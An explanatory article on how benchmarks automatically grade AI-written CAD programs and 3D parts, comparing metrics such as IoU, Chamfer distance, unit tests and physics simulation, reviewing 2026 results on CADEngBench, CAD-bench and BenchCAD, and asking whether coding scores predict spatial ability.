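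GPT-6 Astra made half of the pictures by simplifying photographs, which could have given it an advantage. A conventional algorithm made the other half, and on those Astra still led GPT-5.6 Sol by 57.3% to 32.3%. Astra's accuracy on these pictures rose from 48% with 16 × 16 pixels to 67% with 64 × 64, while the other models gained little or nothing from the extra detail. The larger grid has 4,096 numbers, none of which means much by itself, so Astra must be combining many of them into a recognisable shape. This is a form of the assembly that Luo and colleagues found lacking in 2025 models, but recognising a flat picture of a frog doesn't require working out a length, an angle or a volume.

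## How can a shape be graded automatically?

SWE-bench uses tests that the maintainers of Django and the other projects had already written. Designs for mechanical parts don't usually come with tests, so whoever builds a benchmark for them has to decide what to check and write the checks.

A request for a part also rarely has a single correct answer. "A plate with four bolt holes" doesn't specify whether the corners are sharp or rounded, and *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) notes that different constructions can satisfy the same engineering requirements. But a part can match the intended shape almost everywhere and still be useless because one hole is in the wrong place. A good grader therefore has to judge differences by whether they matter rather than by their size.

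### Programs that build parts

Many benchmarks have models write CAD programs, which build three-dimensional parts, in the Python library CadQuery. The program below adapts an example from CadQuery's *QuickStart*. It builds a plate of 100 × 60 × 10 mm with a 5 mm hole near each corner, 10 mm in from the edges:

```python
import cadquery as cq

length, width, thickness = 100, 60, 10
diameter, margin = 5, 10

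plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .rect(length - 2*margin, width - 2*margin, forConstruction=True)
    .vertices()
    .hole(diameter)
)
```

`box` makes a solid plate, and the next line selects its top face. `rect` draws an 80 × 40 mm rectangle on that face as a guide that doesn't become part of the plate. `vertices` selects the rectangle's corners, and `hole` drills through the plate at each one.

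CadQuery stores the result as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which lists the solid's faces, edges and corners and how they connect. Another programmer might get the same solid from different code, for example by subtracting four cylinders from a block, so graders usually examine the solid rather than the code.

### Does the program produce a solid?

The simplest check is to run the program. *CADEngBench*, a benchmark by Singh and Dubey presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes this the first of four levels of checks. A larger version from August 2026, by Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, describes the procedure. The program has to run and create at least one valid solid, and the grader must be able to save the solid in STEP, a standard exchange format, and load it again. This check doesn't compare the solid with the request, so a plain cube would always pass.

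A benchmark's treatment of invalid programs also affects its other scores. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* that many studies leave failed programs out of their average similarity scores. If one model builds ten parts with an average score of 0.8, and another builds only the five easiest with an average of 0.9, the second looks better. Counting its five failures as zero would lower its average to 0.45.

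### Comparing the part with a reference

Many benchmarks measure how close the generated part comes to a reference part. Intersection over union (IoU) compares volumes. For a generated solid G and a reference R,

IoU = volume of (G ∩ R) / volume of (G ∪ R),

where G ∩ R is the space that both solids fill and G ∪ R is the space that at least one of them fills. Identical solids score 1.

Suppose a model leaves out all four holes. Its plate has a volume of 100 × 60 × 10 = 60,000 mm³. Each hole would remove π × 2.5² × 10, or about 196 mm³, so the reference has a volume of about 59,215 mm³. The reference lies entirely inside the model's plate, so the IoU is 59,215 / 60,000, or about 0.987, even though the plate can't be bolted down without its holes.

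Chamfer distance compares surfaces. The grader scatters points over both surfaces and measures the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. *TraceCAD* (2026) uses this version:

CD = average of d(x, Y)² over all x in X + average of d(y, X)² over all y in Y,

where X and Y are the two sets of points and d(x, Y) is the distance from x to the nearest point in Y. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, without squaring, so it measures the worst deviation instead of the average.

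The table gives the results of all three measures for four imperfect plates. In this example, the plate has to fit over four fixed bolts, each 4 mm thick, and the request doesn't mention the corners. The Chamfer distances are approximate and are calculated from the complete surfaces instead of samples.

| Plate | IoU | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance | Fits the bolts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
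| No holes | 0.987 | 0.34 mm² | 5.0 mm | no |
| Each hole 1 mm too close to the end of the plate | 0.993 | 0.04 mm² | 1.0 mm | no |
| 0.2 mm too thick | 0.980 | 0.02 mm² | 0.1 mm | yes |
| Corners rounded to a 12 mm radius | 0.979 | 0.5 mm² | 5.0 mm | yes |

Both useless plates have a higher IoU than either usable one. No cut-off on either of the other two measures accepts both usable plates and rejects both useless ones.

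Random sampling makes the Chamfer distance even less precise. *TraceCAD* takes 2,048 points from each surface, which on this plate would be almost 3 mm apart. Two separate samples from identical plates would then have a Chamfer distance of about 4.9 mm², far more than leaving out every hole would add. With the 50,000 points that *DrawScore* (2026) uses, that distance falls to about 0.2 mm².

Other measures give small features more weight. *CAD-WAM* (2026) also calculates a Chamfer distance for sharp edges alone. The plate's four holes account for about 16% of its edge length but only 4% of its surface area. *CAD-WAM* also compares the Euler characteristic, which for a triangle mesh is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles. It is 2 for a plate without holes and falls by 2 with each through-hole, so the correct plate has a value of −6. This comparison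 detects a missing hole but not a misplaced one.

### Unit tests for shapes

Mallis and colleagues propose testing what the request asks for instead of comparing the part with a reference. Their CADTests are short Python programs that measure the B-rep. For the plate, some of the tests might be:

```python
box = plate.val().BoundingBox()
assert abs(box.xlen - 100) < 0.1
assert plate.solids().size() == 1
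assert plate.faces("%CYLINDER").size() == 4
```

The last line counts cylindrical faces, so it rejects the plate without holes. But it accepts holes that are in the wrong place or stop halfway through, and it rejects the usable plate with rounded corners because each rounded corner is another cylindrical face. A better test would check that the points along each bolt's path are in empty space all the way through the plate.

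Mallis and colleagues had an AI model write two sets of tests for each of 200 parts, one for a detailed request and one for a vaguer request. To find gaps in the tests, they used deliberately faulty versions of each part, called mutants, such as a disc with an off-centre hole. The model then revised the tests in up to four rounds. The goal was for the tests to accept the correct part and reject every mutant.

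The finished tests caught 78.7% of mutants not used in revision for the detailed requests and 73.0% for the vaguer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the tests and these mutants, so the mutants may leave out the same kinds of error that the tests miss.

Five experts also judged 125 generated parts. When most of them said that one part matched its request and another didn't, the test score ranked the matching part higher about 85% of the time. Chamfer distance did so 67% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately, so even people find some of these requests ambiguous.

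### Changing the dimensions

Engineers often reuse a design at a different size. The program above calculates the hole positions from the length and width, but a model could instead write the coordinates directly into the code, 40 mm either side of the centre. Both programs build the same 100 mm plate. If the length is changed to 80 mm, the first program moves the holes inwards, while the second cuts half a hole out of each end.

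To catch this, the grader rebuilds the part with several values of a parameter. In Singh and colleagues' version, the part passes if, at every value tested,

- the program produces a valid solid,
- the intended feature has the right measurement, and
- the features that should stay the same haven't changed.

They grade edits to existing designs in a similar way, by measuring the requested change and checking that the edit altered nothing it shouldn't have. These two checks correspond to SWE-bench's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, respectively.

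Trying a few values of one parameter can miss a bad combination. Suppose the plate's length may be anything from 40 to 200 mm and the margin anything from 8 to 20 mm. A length of 40 mm works with the usual 10 mm margin, and a 20 mm margin works with the usual length of 100 mm. But with a length of 40 mm and a margin of 20 mm, the left and right holes are in the same place. The condition that at least 5 mm of metal must remain between them is

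length − 2 × margin − diameter ≥ 5.

A constraint solver can search the whole permitted range for values that break such a condition. Singh and Dubey use the solver Z3 alongside their trial values. But the solver works with equations, so its answer is useful only if the program builds the part that the equations describe.

Solvers can also help create a design. *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD* (2025) presents a language in which a model specifies how parts of a drawing relate, and a solver computes the geometry. In tests on 2D drawings, the results looked about as good as those from a widely used CAD language and were much easier to edit.

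### Testing whether the part works

Another way to grade a part is to calculate how it would behave. For simple shapes, a textbook formula is enough. If one end of a solid plate is clamped and a force F pushes down on the other, the highest bending stress is 6FL / (wt²), where L is the length, w the width and t the thickness. For the plate without its holes, a force of 100 newtons gives a stress of 10 megapascals, and halving the thickness would quadruple it.

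Singh and Dubey's fourth level uses formulas of this kind. The larger version of CADEngBench replaces them with finite element analysis, which divides the part into many small pieces and calculates how the load deforms them. The grader runs the same analysis on the reference part and compares the results. In one example, a parameter that should have changed only the radius of a flange also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The simulation ran without errors at every setting, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference.

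### What CADEngBench found

The first version of CADEngBench has 40 tasks from 12 fields of engineering:

| Level | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| L0 | the program runs and produces a valid solid |
| L1 | the geometry matches the specification |
| L2 | the design adapts when parameters change, and the constraints hold |
| L3 | the part passes physical calculations |

Singh and Dubey tested five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, passing every level on 22 of the 40 tasks. CADCoder, a model specialised in CAD code, passed 39 tasks at L0 but only two at L2 and one overall. Repeated attempts improved the results of the leading commercial models but not those of CADCoder.

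Singh and Dubey conclude that current systems fail mainly at L2. The larger version supports this less clearly. All eight models tested on it passed the parameter check more often than the L1 check on dimensions, features and basic manufacturing rules. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the parameter check on 41.4% of the parts and the L1 check on 28.3%. But the larger version changes only one parameter per part and doesn't use Z3, so its parameter check may be easier.

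In the first version, models did much better with detailed instructions, passing 20 of 60 attempts with the most detailed prompts and 1 of 60 with the vaguest. Mallis and colleagues found the opposite. In one of their set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test for 71.5% of the vaguer requests and 58.0% of the detailed ones.

The difference probably comes from the graders. CADTests check only the requirements stated in a request, so a model has fewer ways to fail when the request is vaguer. If CADEngBench requires the same dimensions whether or not the prompt gives them, a model with a vague prompt has to guess. The result of 1 in 60 would then be weak evidence about geometric ability, much as failing a software task is weak evidence about coding ability when the tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention.

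### From a cube to a working gearbox

*CAD-bench*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, goes furthest in testing whether parts work. Its 17 tasks start with a cube and end with four parts that have to work mechanically, three of them gearboxes. The grader simulates the physics of each gearbox in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and checks whether it transmits the required motion.

A near match can be of little use, as gears show. Suppose two gears have 20 and 40 teeth, and each tooth adds 1 mm to a gear's effective diameter. Their axles should be (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 mm apart. With standard teeth, placing the axles 1 mm farther apart halves the depth to which the teeth mesh.

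The full paper, *CAD-bench*, reports 32 complete runs by agents using GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini in April 2026. These are the averages for six of the tasks:

| Task | Agents built a part | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped block | 100% | 100% |
| Flange | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| M3 screw | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Simple gearbox | 84.4% | 31.6% |
| Matching bolt and nut | 93.8% | 7.1% |
| Right-angle gearbox | 96.9% | 4.0% |

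Agents built the right-angle gearbox in 31 of 32 runs, but their average score for how well it worked was 4.0%. A grader that checked only for a valid file would have made the gearbox look like one of the easier tasks. The AI models tested are no longer the newest, so the low score doesn't show what current agents can do.

The best agent scored 67.7% overall, and the best model without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.9%. The four functional tasks count for 40% of the score. If the four difficulty groups counted equally, Gemini would score 72.7%.

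### Understanding or engineering convention?

Some of these checks depend on conventions more than on shape. CAD-bench gives zero to a perfect cube in the wrong position. The rule is fair because the instructions specify the position, but a machinist would just move the cube. If a model builds the example plate correctly but puts a corner at the origin instead of the centre, the plate's IoU with the reference falls to about 0.07 unless the grader aligns the two first.

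The larger CADEngBench also requires walls at least 1 mm thick and holes at least 2 mm wide where these rules apply. Singh and colleagues describe such rules as general screening, not proof that a factory could make the part. An M3 screw has to follow a published standard, which a model can learn without being able to represent the shape of a thread.

The parameter check tests both programming and geometry. A model that writes fixed coordinates for the holes may have a good grasp of the plate's geometry and just write careless code. But making the holes follow the edges requires identifying which relations define the design, which is part of constructing a shape under constraints.

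Simulation depends least on convention. One of CAD-bench's own test cases is a rigid bar that joins the gearbox's axle holes. It has plausible holes and about the right overall size, but it scores zero because it can't turn. But a failed gearbox might reflect ignorance of how engineers shape gear teeth rather than poor spatial reasoning. A test could separate the two by supplying the tooth profile and asking the model only to position the gears.

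### False acceptances compared with software

Tests for shapes let through many wrong answers, but software tests do too. The figures below are the share of wrong solutions that each grader accepts:

| Grader | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro's tests, according to Datacurve | 8.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified's tests, for one leading agent | about 44% |
| CADTests, detailed requests | 21.3% |
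| CADTests, vaguer requests | 27.0% |
| CADEngBench, if it checked only for a valid solid | 30% |

The estimate of about 44% comes from the stronger tests in SWE-ABS. The last row comes from the larger CADEngBench, where 1,968 of 2,400 programs failed to produce a valid solid or broke a stated requirement. Of these, 598 produced a valid solid but broke a requirement.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Mallis and colleagues' wrong parts are deliberate near misses, while many wrong answers in the other rows are agents' own mistakes, which may be easier to catch. Still, there is no sign that good tests for shapes are much worse than the software tests researchers already use.

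CAD-bench gives partial credit, so when it errs, it scores a part too high. A flange missing all four bolt holes gets 17.6%, about half what a general geometry comparison would give it. But a threaded screw with no socket for a key gets 62.9%, and a flange whose circle of bolt holes is 1 mm too small gets 80%, though its bolts may not fit.

As with software, extra tests can reject good solutions. CADTests uses about 15 tests per request. If each one independently rejected 1% of correct parts, together they would reject about 14%. When the researchers moved, turned or, for the vaguer requests, resized a correct part, 8% to 11% of the tests rejected it.

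## How well do coding agents build three-dimensional objects?

AI models became much better at writing CAD programs during 2026, especially when they could run code and check the result. On BenchCAD, a benchmark of industrial parts, leading general-purpose models that wrote a program directly from pictures of a part reached an average IoU of about 0.28 in May. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. BenchCAD also tests whether models can answer questions about a part and change its design.

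### What BenchCAD contains

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 CadQuery programs from 106 families of parts, including bevel gears, compression springs, twist drills, brackets and bearings. Each family is a template with adjustable dimensions and optional features. For example, an easy coil spring has evenly spaced turns, while a hard one may have uneven spacing and ends ground flat.

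For 52 of the families, the dimensions come from published engineering standards. The researchers ran every program and threw out any that crashed, took more than 30 seconds or produced no proper solid. An expert then looked at pictures of the remaining parts. The parts are still artificial, because they come from the researchers' templates rather than from engineering companies' files. A part with dimensions from a standard also may not meet all of that standard's rules on tolerances and materials.

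The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision2Code | four pictures of a part | a program that builds the part | 17,900 parts |
| Vision QA | pictures and a question | a number | 2,400 questions |
| Code QA | the part's program and a question | a number | the same 2,400 questions |
| Code Edit | a program and a written instruction | the changed program | 748 edits |

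### The same question from a picture and from code

Most of the questions ask for a count or a proportion, such as how many teeth a gear has or how its diameter at the base of the teeth compares with its diameter at the tips. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model has failed to see something if it answers correctly from the code but not from the pictures. If it also does badly with the code, they conclude that it understands CAD operations poorly.

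The table gives the total scores and the scores on questions about spatial reasoning:

| Model | Total, pictures | Total, code | Spatial, pictures | Spatial, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.587 | 0.836 | 0.688 | 0.537 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.526 | 0.801 | 0.668 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 0.530 | 0.829 | 0.614 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.3, thinking | 0.514 | 0.821 | 0.534 | 0.730 |
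| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.726 | 0.396 | 0.688 |
| Blank picture or no code | 0.375 | 0.223 | 0.296 | 0.420 |

All these models did much better overall with the code than with pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best total from pictures, but it scored only 0.21 above the score for a blank picture. With the code, it scored 0.61 above the blank version.

The comparison shows that models get much less information from the pictures than from the code, but not that they reason well about shapes without having to see them. The number of teeth on a gear may be written in its program, in which case the model only has to find it. A model given pictures has to count the teeth, and to work out a proportion it has to measure two lengths accurately.

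Exact code didn't help every model with the spatial questions. When the models read the code instead of looking at the pictures, GPT-5.3's score rose by almost 0.2, but Gemini's fell by 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 0.07 with thinking turned off and rose slightly with it on. Gemini's errors with the code can't come from misreading the pictures, so at least some of the difficulty lies in working out the shape that a program describes. A useful third version of the test would give models the pictures and a list of measurements. If the total scores then matched those for code, the main problem with the pictures would be taking measurements from them.

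The scores may include partial credit for near misses, rather than being percentages of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues count a proportion as correct in one place if it is within 5% of the true value, but elsewhere they mention a "symmetric ratio" score, which would normally give partial credit. Partial credit could also explain why answers without any picture score as high as 0.375.

### Changing an existing part

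In Code Edit, the score measures how much of the difference between the old part and the target the model has removed:

score = (IoU of the new part − IoU of the old part) / (1 − IoU of the old part),

where both IoUs compare the part with the target. The score can't go below 0. GPT-5.3 did best with 0.865, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.853 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.837, all with thinking switched on.

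One failure involves the end cap of a motor. The original program drills a hole in a round flange and then adds a boss, a raised disc, which covers the hole. The instruction asks for a wider cut "through the flange", and in the target the new hole goes through both the flange and the boss. Three of four models inserted the new hole before the step that adds the boss, so the boss covered that hole too. The old part had an IoU of 0.941 with the target and the edited part reached 0.961, so the edit closed 0.02 of the 0.059 gap, for a score of 0.34.

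This looks like a state-tracking failure, because the effect of a drilling command depends on what the program has already built. But the instruction doesn't mention the boss, and the three models did cut through the flange. An engineer might have wanted either part, so this could also be a false rejection.

The models relied heavily on the numbers in the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the text with pictures of the finished part, the average scores of four OpenAI models fell to between 0.04 and 0.34. The models could sometimes detect a new hole, but the pictures didn't include exact values, such as a new radius of 5.85. In principle, a model could estimate the radius by comparing the pictures with the known dimensions in the program, but it had to reply with finished code.

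### The first image-to-code results

Vision2Code is the task on which developers now report scores for their own models. According to BenchCAD's project page, the grader divides space into a 64 × 64 × 64 grid of cubes and calculates the IoU from the cubes that each part fills. On a plate 100 mm long, each cube would be about 1.6 mm wide, so the grader could easily miss that a hole is 1 mm out of place.

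These are some of the results from May 2026:

| Model | IoU | Programs that ran | Key operations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADEvolve v3, a CAD specialist | 0.750 | 92.7% | 0.372 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.500 | 5.6% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 0.279 | 79.8% | 0.567 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.274 | 94.0% | 0.477 |
| GPT-5.3, thinking | 0.207 | 67.5% | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 87.0% | 0.468 |

The models' ranking depends on the metric. OpenAI's o3 seems to be the best general-purpose model by IoU, but 94% of its programs failed, and its average IoU evidently excludes them. CADEvolve v3 matches the shapes best but has the lowest score in the table for using the same key operations as the reference programs. Rankings also changed with the metric in CADBench, an evaluation covering more than 1.4 million programs.

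Matching the reference program's operations is a questionable goal in itself, because different operations can produce the same shape. GPT-5.3 used `cylinder` in only 4.5% of the cases where the reference program did, but it often used `circle` and `extrude`, which can make the same cylinder by drawing a circle and extending it upwards. Other missing operations do change the part. For a bracket with a twist in the middle, the model's program had no twisting operation and produced two brackets at right angles instead.

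Many parts had roughly the right shape but faced the wrong way. For GPT-4o, allowing the grader to rotate the part in 90-degree steps raised the IoU by an average of 0.05 when the reference program started from the horizontal plane, and by more than 0.2 when it started from a vertical one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models default to the horizontal plane because most published CAD programs start there.

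The models also seem to have gained little from seeing a part from several sides. In one test, reducing the four pictures to a single front view lowered the overall score only from 0.240 to 0.215, whereas a model that combined the views well should have lost more.

A small model can do well on BenchCAD if it has trained on similar parts. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on BenchCAD's families, and it reached an IoU of 0.752. When they left ten families out of the training data, the IoU on those families was 0.464, compared with 0.761 for the version that had trained on them. A high score can therefore come from familiarity with the templates. Newer models could also benefit from this, because anyone can download the BenchCAD programs and train on them. The developers plan to make a harder version with parts that are kept private.

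### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic found two faults when it set up Vision2Code for its July 2026 system card. A typo in the benchmark's instructions had swapped the positions of all four cameras, which could explain why some parts faced the wrong way. The grader also rejected programs that returned a plain solid instead of a `Workplane`, the object that CadQuery programs usually build on, even when the geometry was equivalent. Anthropic noticed this with models such as GPT-5.5. BenchCAD's maintainers have accepted both corrections.

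The scores below are averages of five runs on a random sample of 1,000 parts, with each model at its highest effort setting. Anthropic says scores on such samples have come within 0.01 of the score on the full set. In the runs with tools, a model could crop images and run code in a container that held the picture files and standard software libraries.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
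|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 | 0.244 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | 0.299 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 | 0.300 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | 0.455 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | 0.406 |

The figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's September system card. They aren't strictly comparable with the May results, because the benchmark, the sample and the effort settings changed, but all the models in the table were tested under the same conditions. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5, but with tools it did 0.143 better, so a model's score without tools poorly predicts what it can build with them.

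The scores without tools may already be out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes it as the company's best model for designing physical and on-screen objects. The page's benchmark table doesn't include BenchCAD, but it does include Chartography, a test of reading charts, on which the score without tools rose from 44.8% for Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2. If the new model has improved as much at reading pictures of parts, its BenchCAD score could be much higher too.

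### What an agent does with the tools

Anthropic reports that models perform better with more computation, particularly when they have tools to check their intermediate results visually. In a made-up example of this, the target is an L-shaped bracket with a base 10 units long, 6 wide and 1 thick. At the left end, a wall 1 unit thick rises 3 units above the base and spans the base's full width.

1. The agent looks at the four pictures and writes a program. By mistake, it puts the wall at the right end and makes it 2.5 units high.
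2. It runs the program. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and repairs the code.
3. It renders the part from the same four positions as the target pictures.
4. It compares the two sets of pictures, notices that the wall is at the wrong end, and moves it.
5. It measures the pictures again. In the target, the bracket is 0.4 times as high as it is long, but the agent's bracket is only 0.35 times as high. The agent makes the wall higher and checks the result.

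The target has a volume of 60 + 18 = 78 cubic units. The agent's first bracket shares only the base with it, so the IoU is 60 / 93, or 0.65. Moving the wall raises the IoU to 75 / 78, or 0.96, and correcting the height raises it to 1. The agent works from the pictures without needing these numbers, and the grader calculates the IoU at the end.

Most of the gain probably comes from better shapes, and only a small part from repairing crashes. If crashed programs score zero, more than 45% of Opus 5's programs would have to crash without tools for repairs alone to raise its score from 0.366 to 0.821, even if every repaired program matched its target perfectly. In the May tests, only 6% to 10% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs failed to run.

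### Understanding or search?

One interpretation is that the score without tools underestimates how well a model understands shape. Human designers also look at their work and correct it, and nobody would test them by making them write a program without seeing the part. When a comparison shows a mismatch, the agent still has to work out which line of code caused it and how to change that line. In the example, it has to recognise that a shape on the wrong side of a picture means a wrong coordinate in the program.

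The other interpretation is that trial and error replaces understanding. An agent could write a small script that changes one dimension at a time, renders the part and keeps any change that makes the pictures match better. The script would need no information about what the part is. For a part with six dimensions and ten possible values for each, one pass takes 60 renders, whereas trying every combination would take a million.

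However, such a script can only improve a program that already has the right structure. If the program has no twist, changing its dimensions won't turn two separate brackets into a twisted one. That requires recognising the twist in the picture and choosing an operation that can produce it. Search may therefore explain accurate dimensions better than it explains a correct choice of features.

Another example, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, fits both interpretations. In one Frontier-Bench task, Claude Opus 5 had to use the CAD program FreeCAD to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it had no way to view. It repeatedly rebuilt the part by writing its own software to extract the geometry from the pixels, while no competing model with the same set-up succeeded in five attempts. Claude Opus 5 had to know how the lines in a drawing relate to a solid, but it used measurements instead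 of looking at the drawing. Anthropic chose this example for a product announcement, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

Claude Opus 5 can also plan some spatial tasks before acting. In its July system card, Anthropic describes a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles with no instructions, in which the player places pieces by reflecting them. An AI judge reviewing the game record reported that the model had derived an equation for the reflections and calculated where every piece should go before moving it. However, the game is two-dimensional, and the analysis covers a single run.

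An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same model the same parts under five conditions:

| Condition | Feedback available |
|---|---|
| One program | none |
| Repair only | error messages, but no pictures of the result |
| 20 independent programs | none for the model, but software picks the program whose pictures match best |
| Automatic adjustment | none for the model, but software adjusts the numbers in its first program |
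| 20 successive programs | the model sees pictures of each result before writing the next |

The conditions with 20 programs should also have the same computation limit. If automatic adjustment or picking the best of 20 programs worked as well as letting the model see its results, the model's interpretation of the pictures would add little. If seeing the results worked much better, the model would be learning something from them that a simple search doesn't provide.

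The researchers could also have the model predict, before each render, how the pictures will change. A model that understands the part should predict correctly. They should use new families of parts, because a model that remembers a template may need very little feedback. According to BenchCAD's roadmap, its second version, still in preparation, will cover tool use, feedback and repeated correction.

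### Harder parts, assemblies and scenes

It isn't clear how much a part's complexity affects models' performance on BenchCAD. Zhang and colleagues write that even the strongest reasoning model collapses on the hardest families, with a gap of more than 45 points. But in their table, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate falls only from 57.1% on easy families to 45.5% on hard ones, and GPT-5.3 with thinking does slightly better on hard families (30.9%) than on easy ones (27.4%). The benchmark's difficulty levels may not match how difficult the parts are for models.

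BenchCAD also tests only single parts. It reserves a name for a version with assemblies, but that version hasn't been released. P3D-Bench covers whole assemblies, where small errors can matter more because the parts have to fit together. Suppose a pin 10 mm thick has to slide through a 10.2 mm hole in a 20 mm cube. If an agent makes the hole 9.8 mm wide, the cube still has an IoU of 0.98, but the pin doesn't fit. Scoring the two parts separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

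Writing a program is only one way to do CAD work. CADWorld, from September 2026, tests long tasks inside CAD software. An agent has to keep track of the state of the software as well as the part, since selecting the wrong face can put every later operation in the wrong place. A low score on these tasks could reflect trouble with menus and selections as much as with geometry, as in the tests where agents had to program by looking at a screen.

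Two other benchmarks, VoxelCodeBench and 3DCodeBench, concern voxel objects and procedural scenes. A voxel object consists of small cubes on a grid, like the cubes BenchCAD uses for grading. A procedural scene is generated by code that follows rules, such as a rule for placing trees along a road. These tasks need different skills from mechanical design. A forest can look right with many arrangements of trees, but a plate can be useless if one bolt hole is in the wrong place.

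### What votes show about a 3D scene

When many different results would be acceptable, an evaluator can ask people to choose the better of two scenes. Artificial Analysis uses preference votes to rank models on 55 tasks about 3D scenes, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November 2026.

Voters quickly notice faults that are hard to write a test for, such as a chair that doesn't look like a chair, a lamp that floats above a table or a road that ends in a wall. They can also judge whether a scene fits a vague request, such as one for a cosy kitchen.

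Voters see only the surface of a scene, usually from a few directions, so they can miss a house's missing back wall or a machine part that is hollow where it should be solid. They are also unlikely to notice that a table is 5 cm too low, and they may prefer a scene with attractive lighting to a plainer one with more accurate shapes. Votes also only compare models with each other, so a bridge with a gap in the road beats a bridge with no road at all, even though nobody could cross either.

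Measuring the scene could settle some of these questions. A program can check whether the table legs touch the floor, whether two objects overlap and whether the road is continuous. If the model ranked first in the votes also did best on these checks, that would be much stronger evidence that it builds accurate geometry.

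## Does a high coding score predict ability outside code?

If one general ability lay behind all benchmark scores, a model that did well on SWE-bench would probably do well with shapes, and separate geometry tests would add little. If abilities are largely separate, a company could make its model much better at repairing software while the model stayed poor at reading diagrams. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) calls the first possibility "deep" and the second "contingent". Scores look much the same in both cases, because companies work on many abilities at once and most new models improve on most benchmarks.

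### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines each model's results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, a way of comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores themselves and fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

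| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so a model expected to beat another on one benchmark is expected to beat it on all of them. The index can't prove this assumption, but if it were badly wrong, the predicted scores would often miss the real ones. Epoch AI found a very good match between the two across 39 benchmarks.

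Rank correlations don't need that assumption. They compare the order of the models on two benchmarks, from 1 if the order is the same to −1 if it is reversed. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A coding test and a maths test therefore typically rank models almost as similarly as two maths tests do. However, the categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the 0.68 is weak evidence about vision or shapes.

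The 2025 analysis also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variance. All its listed weights are positive, including 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.24 for CadEval, a test of writing CAD programs. This is the best support in the analysis for expecting a good coding model to design good parts, though both tests involve writing code.

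A second component had large positive weights for office tasks, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It had large negative weights for understanding videos, predicting from a picture where a ball will land, and the hardest tier of a maths benchmark. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 had the highest values on this component, and GPT-5 and several other OpenAI models had the lowest. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

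This component is weak evidence for separate abilities. It was only borderline significant, and SWE-bench Verified isn't among the benchmarks with the largest weights. Two of the computer-use tests with positive weights also require models to read a screen, so the component doesn't cleanly separate agentic ability from vision. However, the analysis filled gaps in the data with scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

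Researchers had already disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

### Why old and new models make benchmarks agree

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose a company releases two models a year, and each year the better coder is the worse of the two at reading pictures:

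| Model | Year | Coding | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 14% |
| B | 1 | 24% | 10% |
| C | 2 | 45% | 38% |
| D | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| E | 3 | 75% | 66% |
| F | 3 | 80% | 60% |

The rank correlation across all six models is 0.83 because all the scores improved from year to year, but within any one year it is −1. Someone choosing between E and F for a job that involves pictures would pick the worse model if they relied on the coding score.

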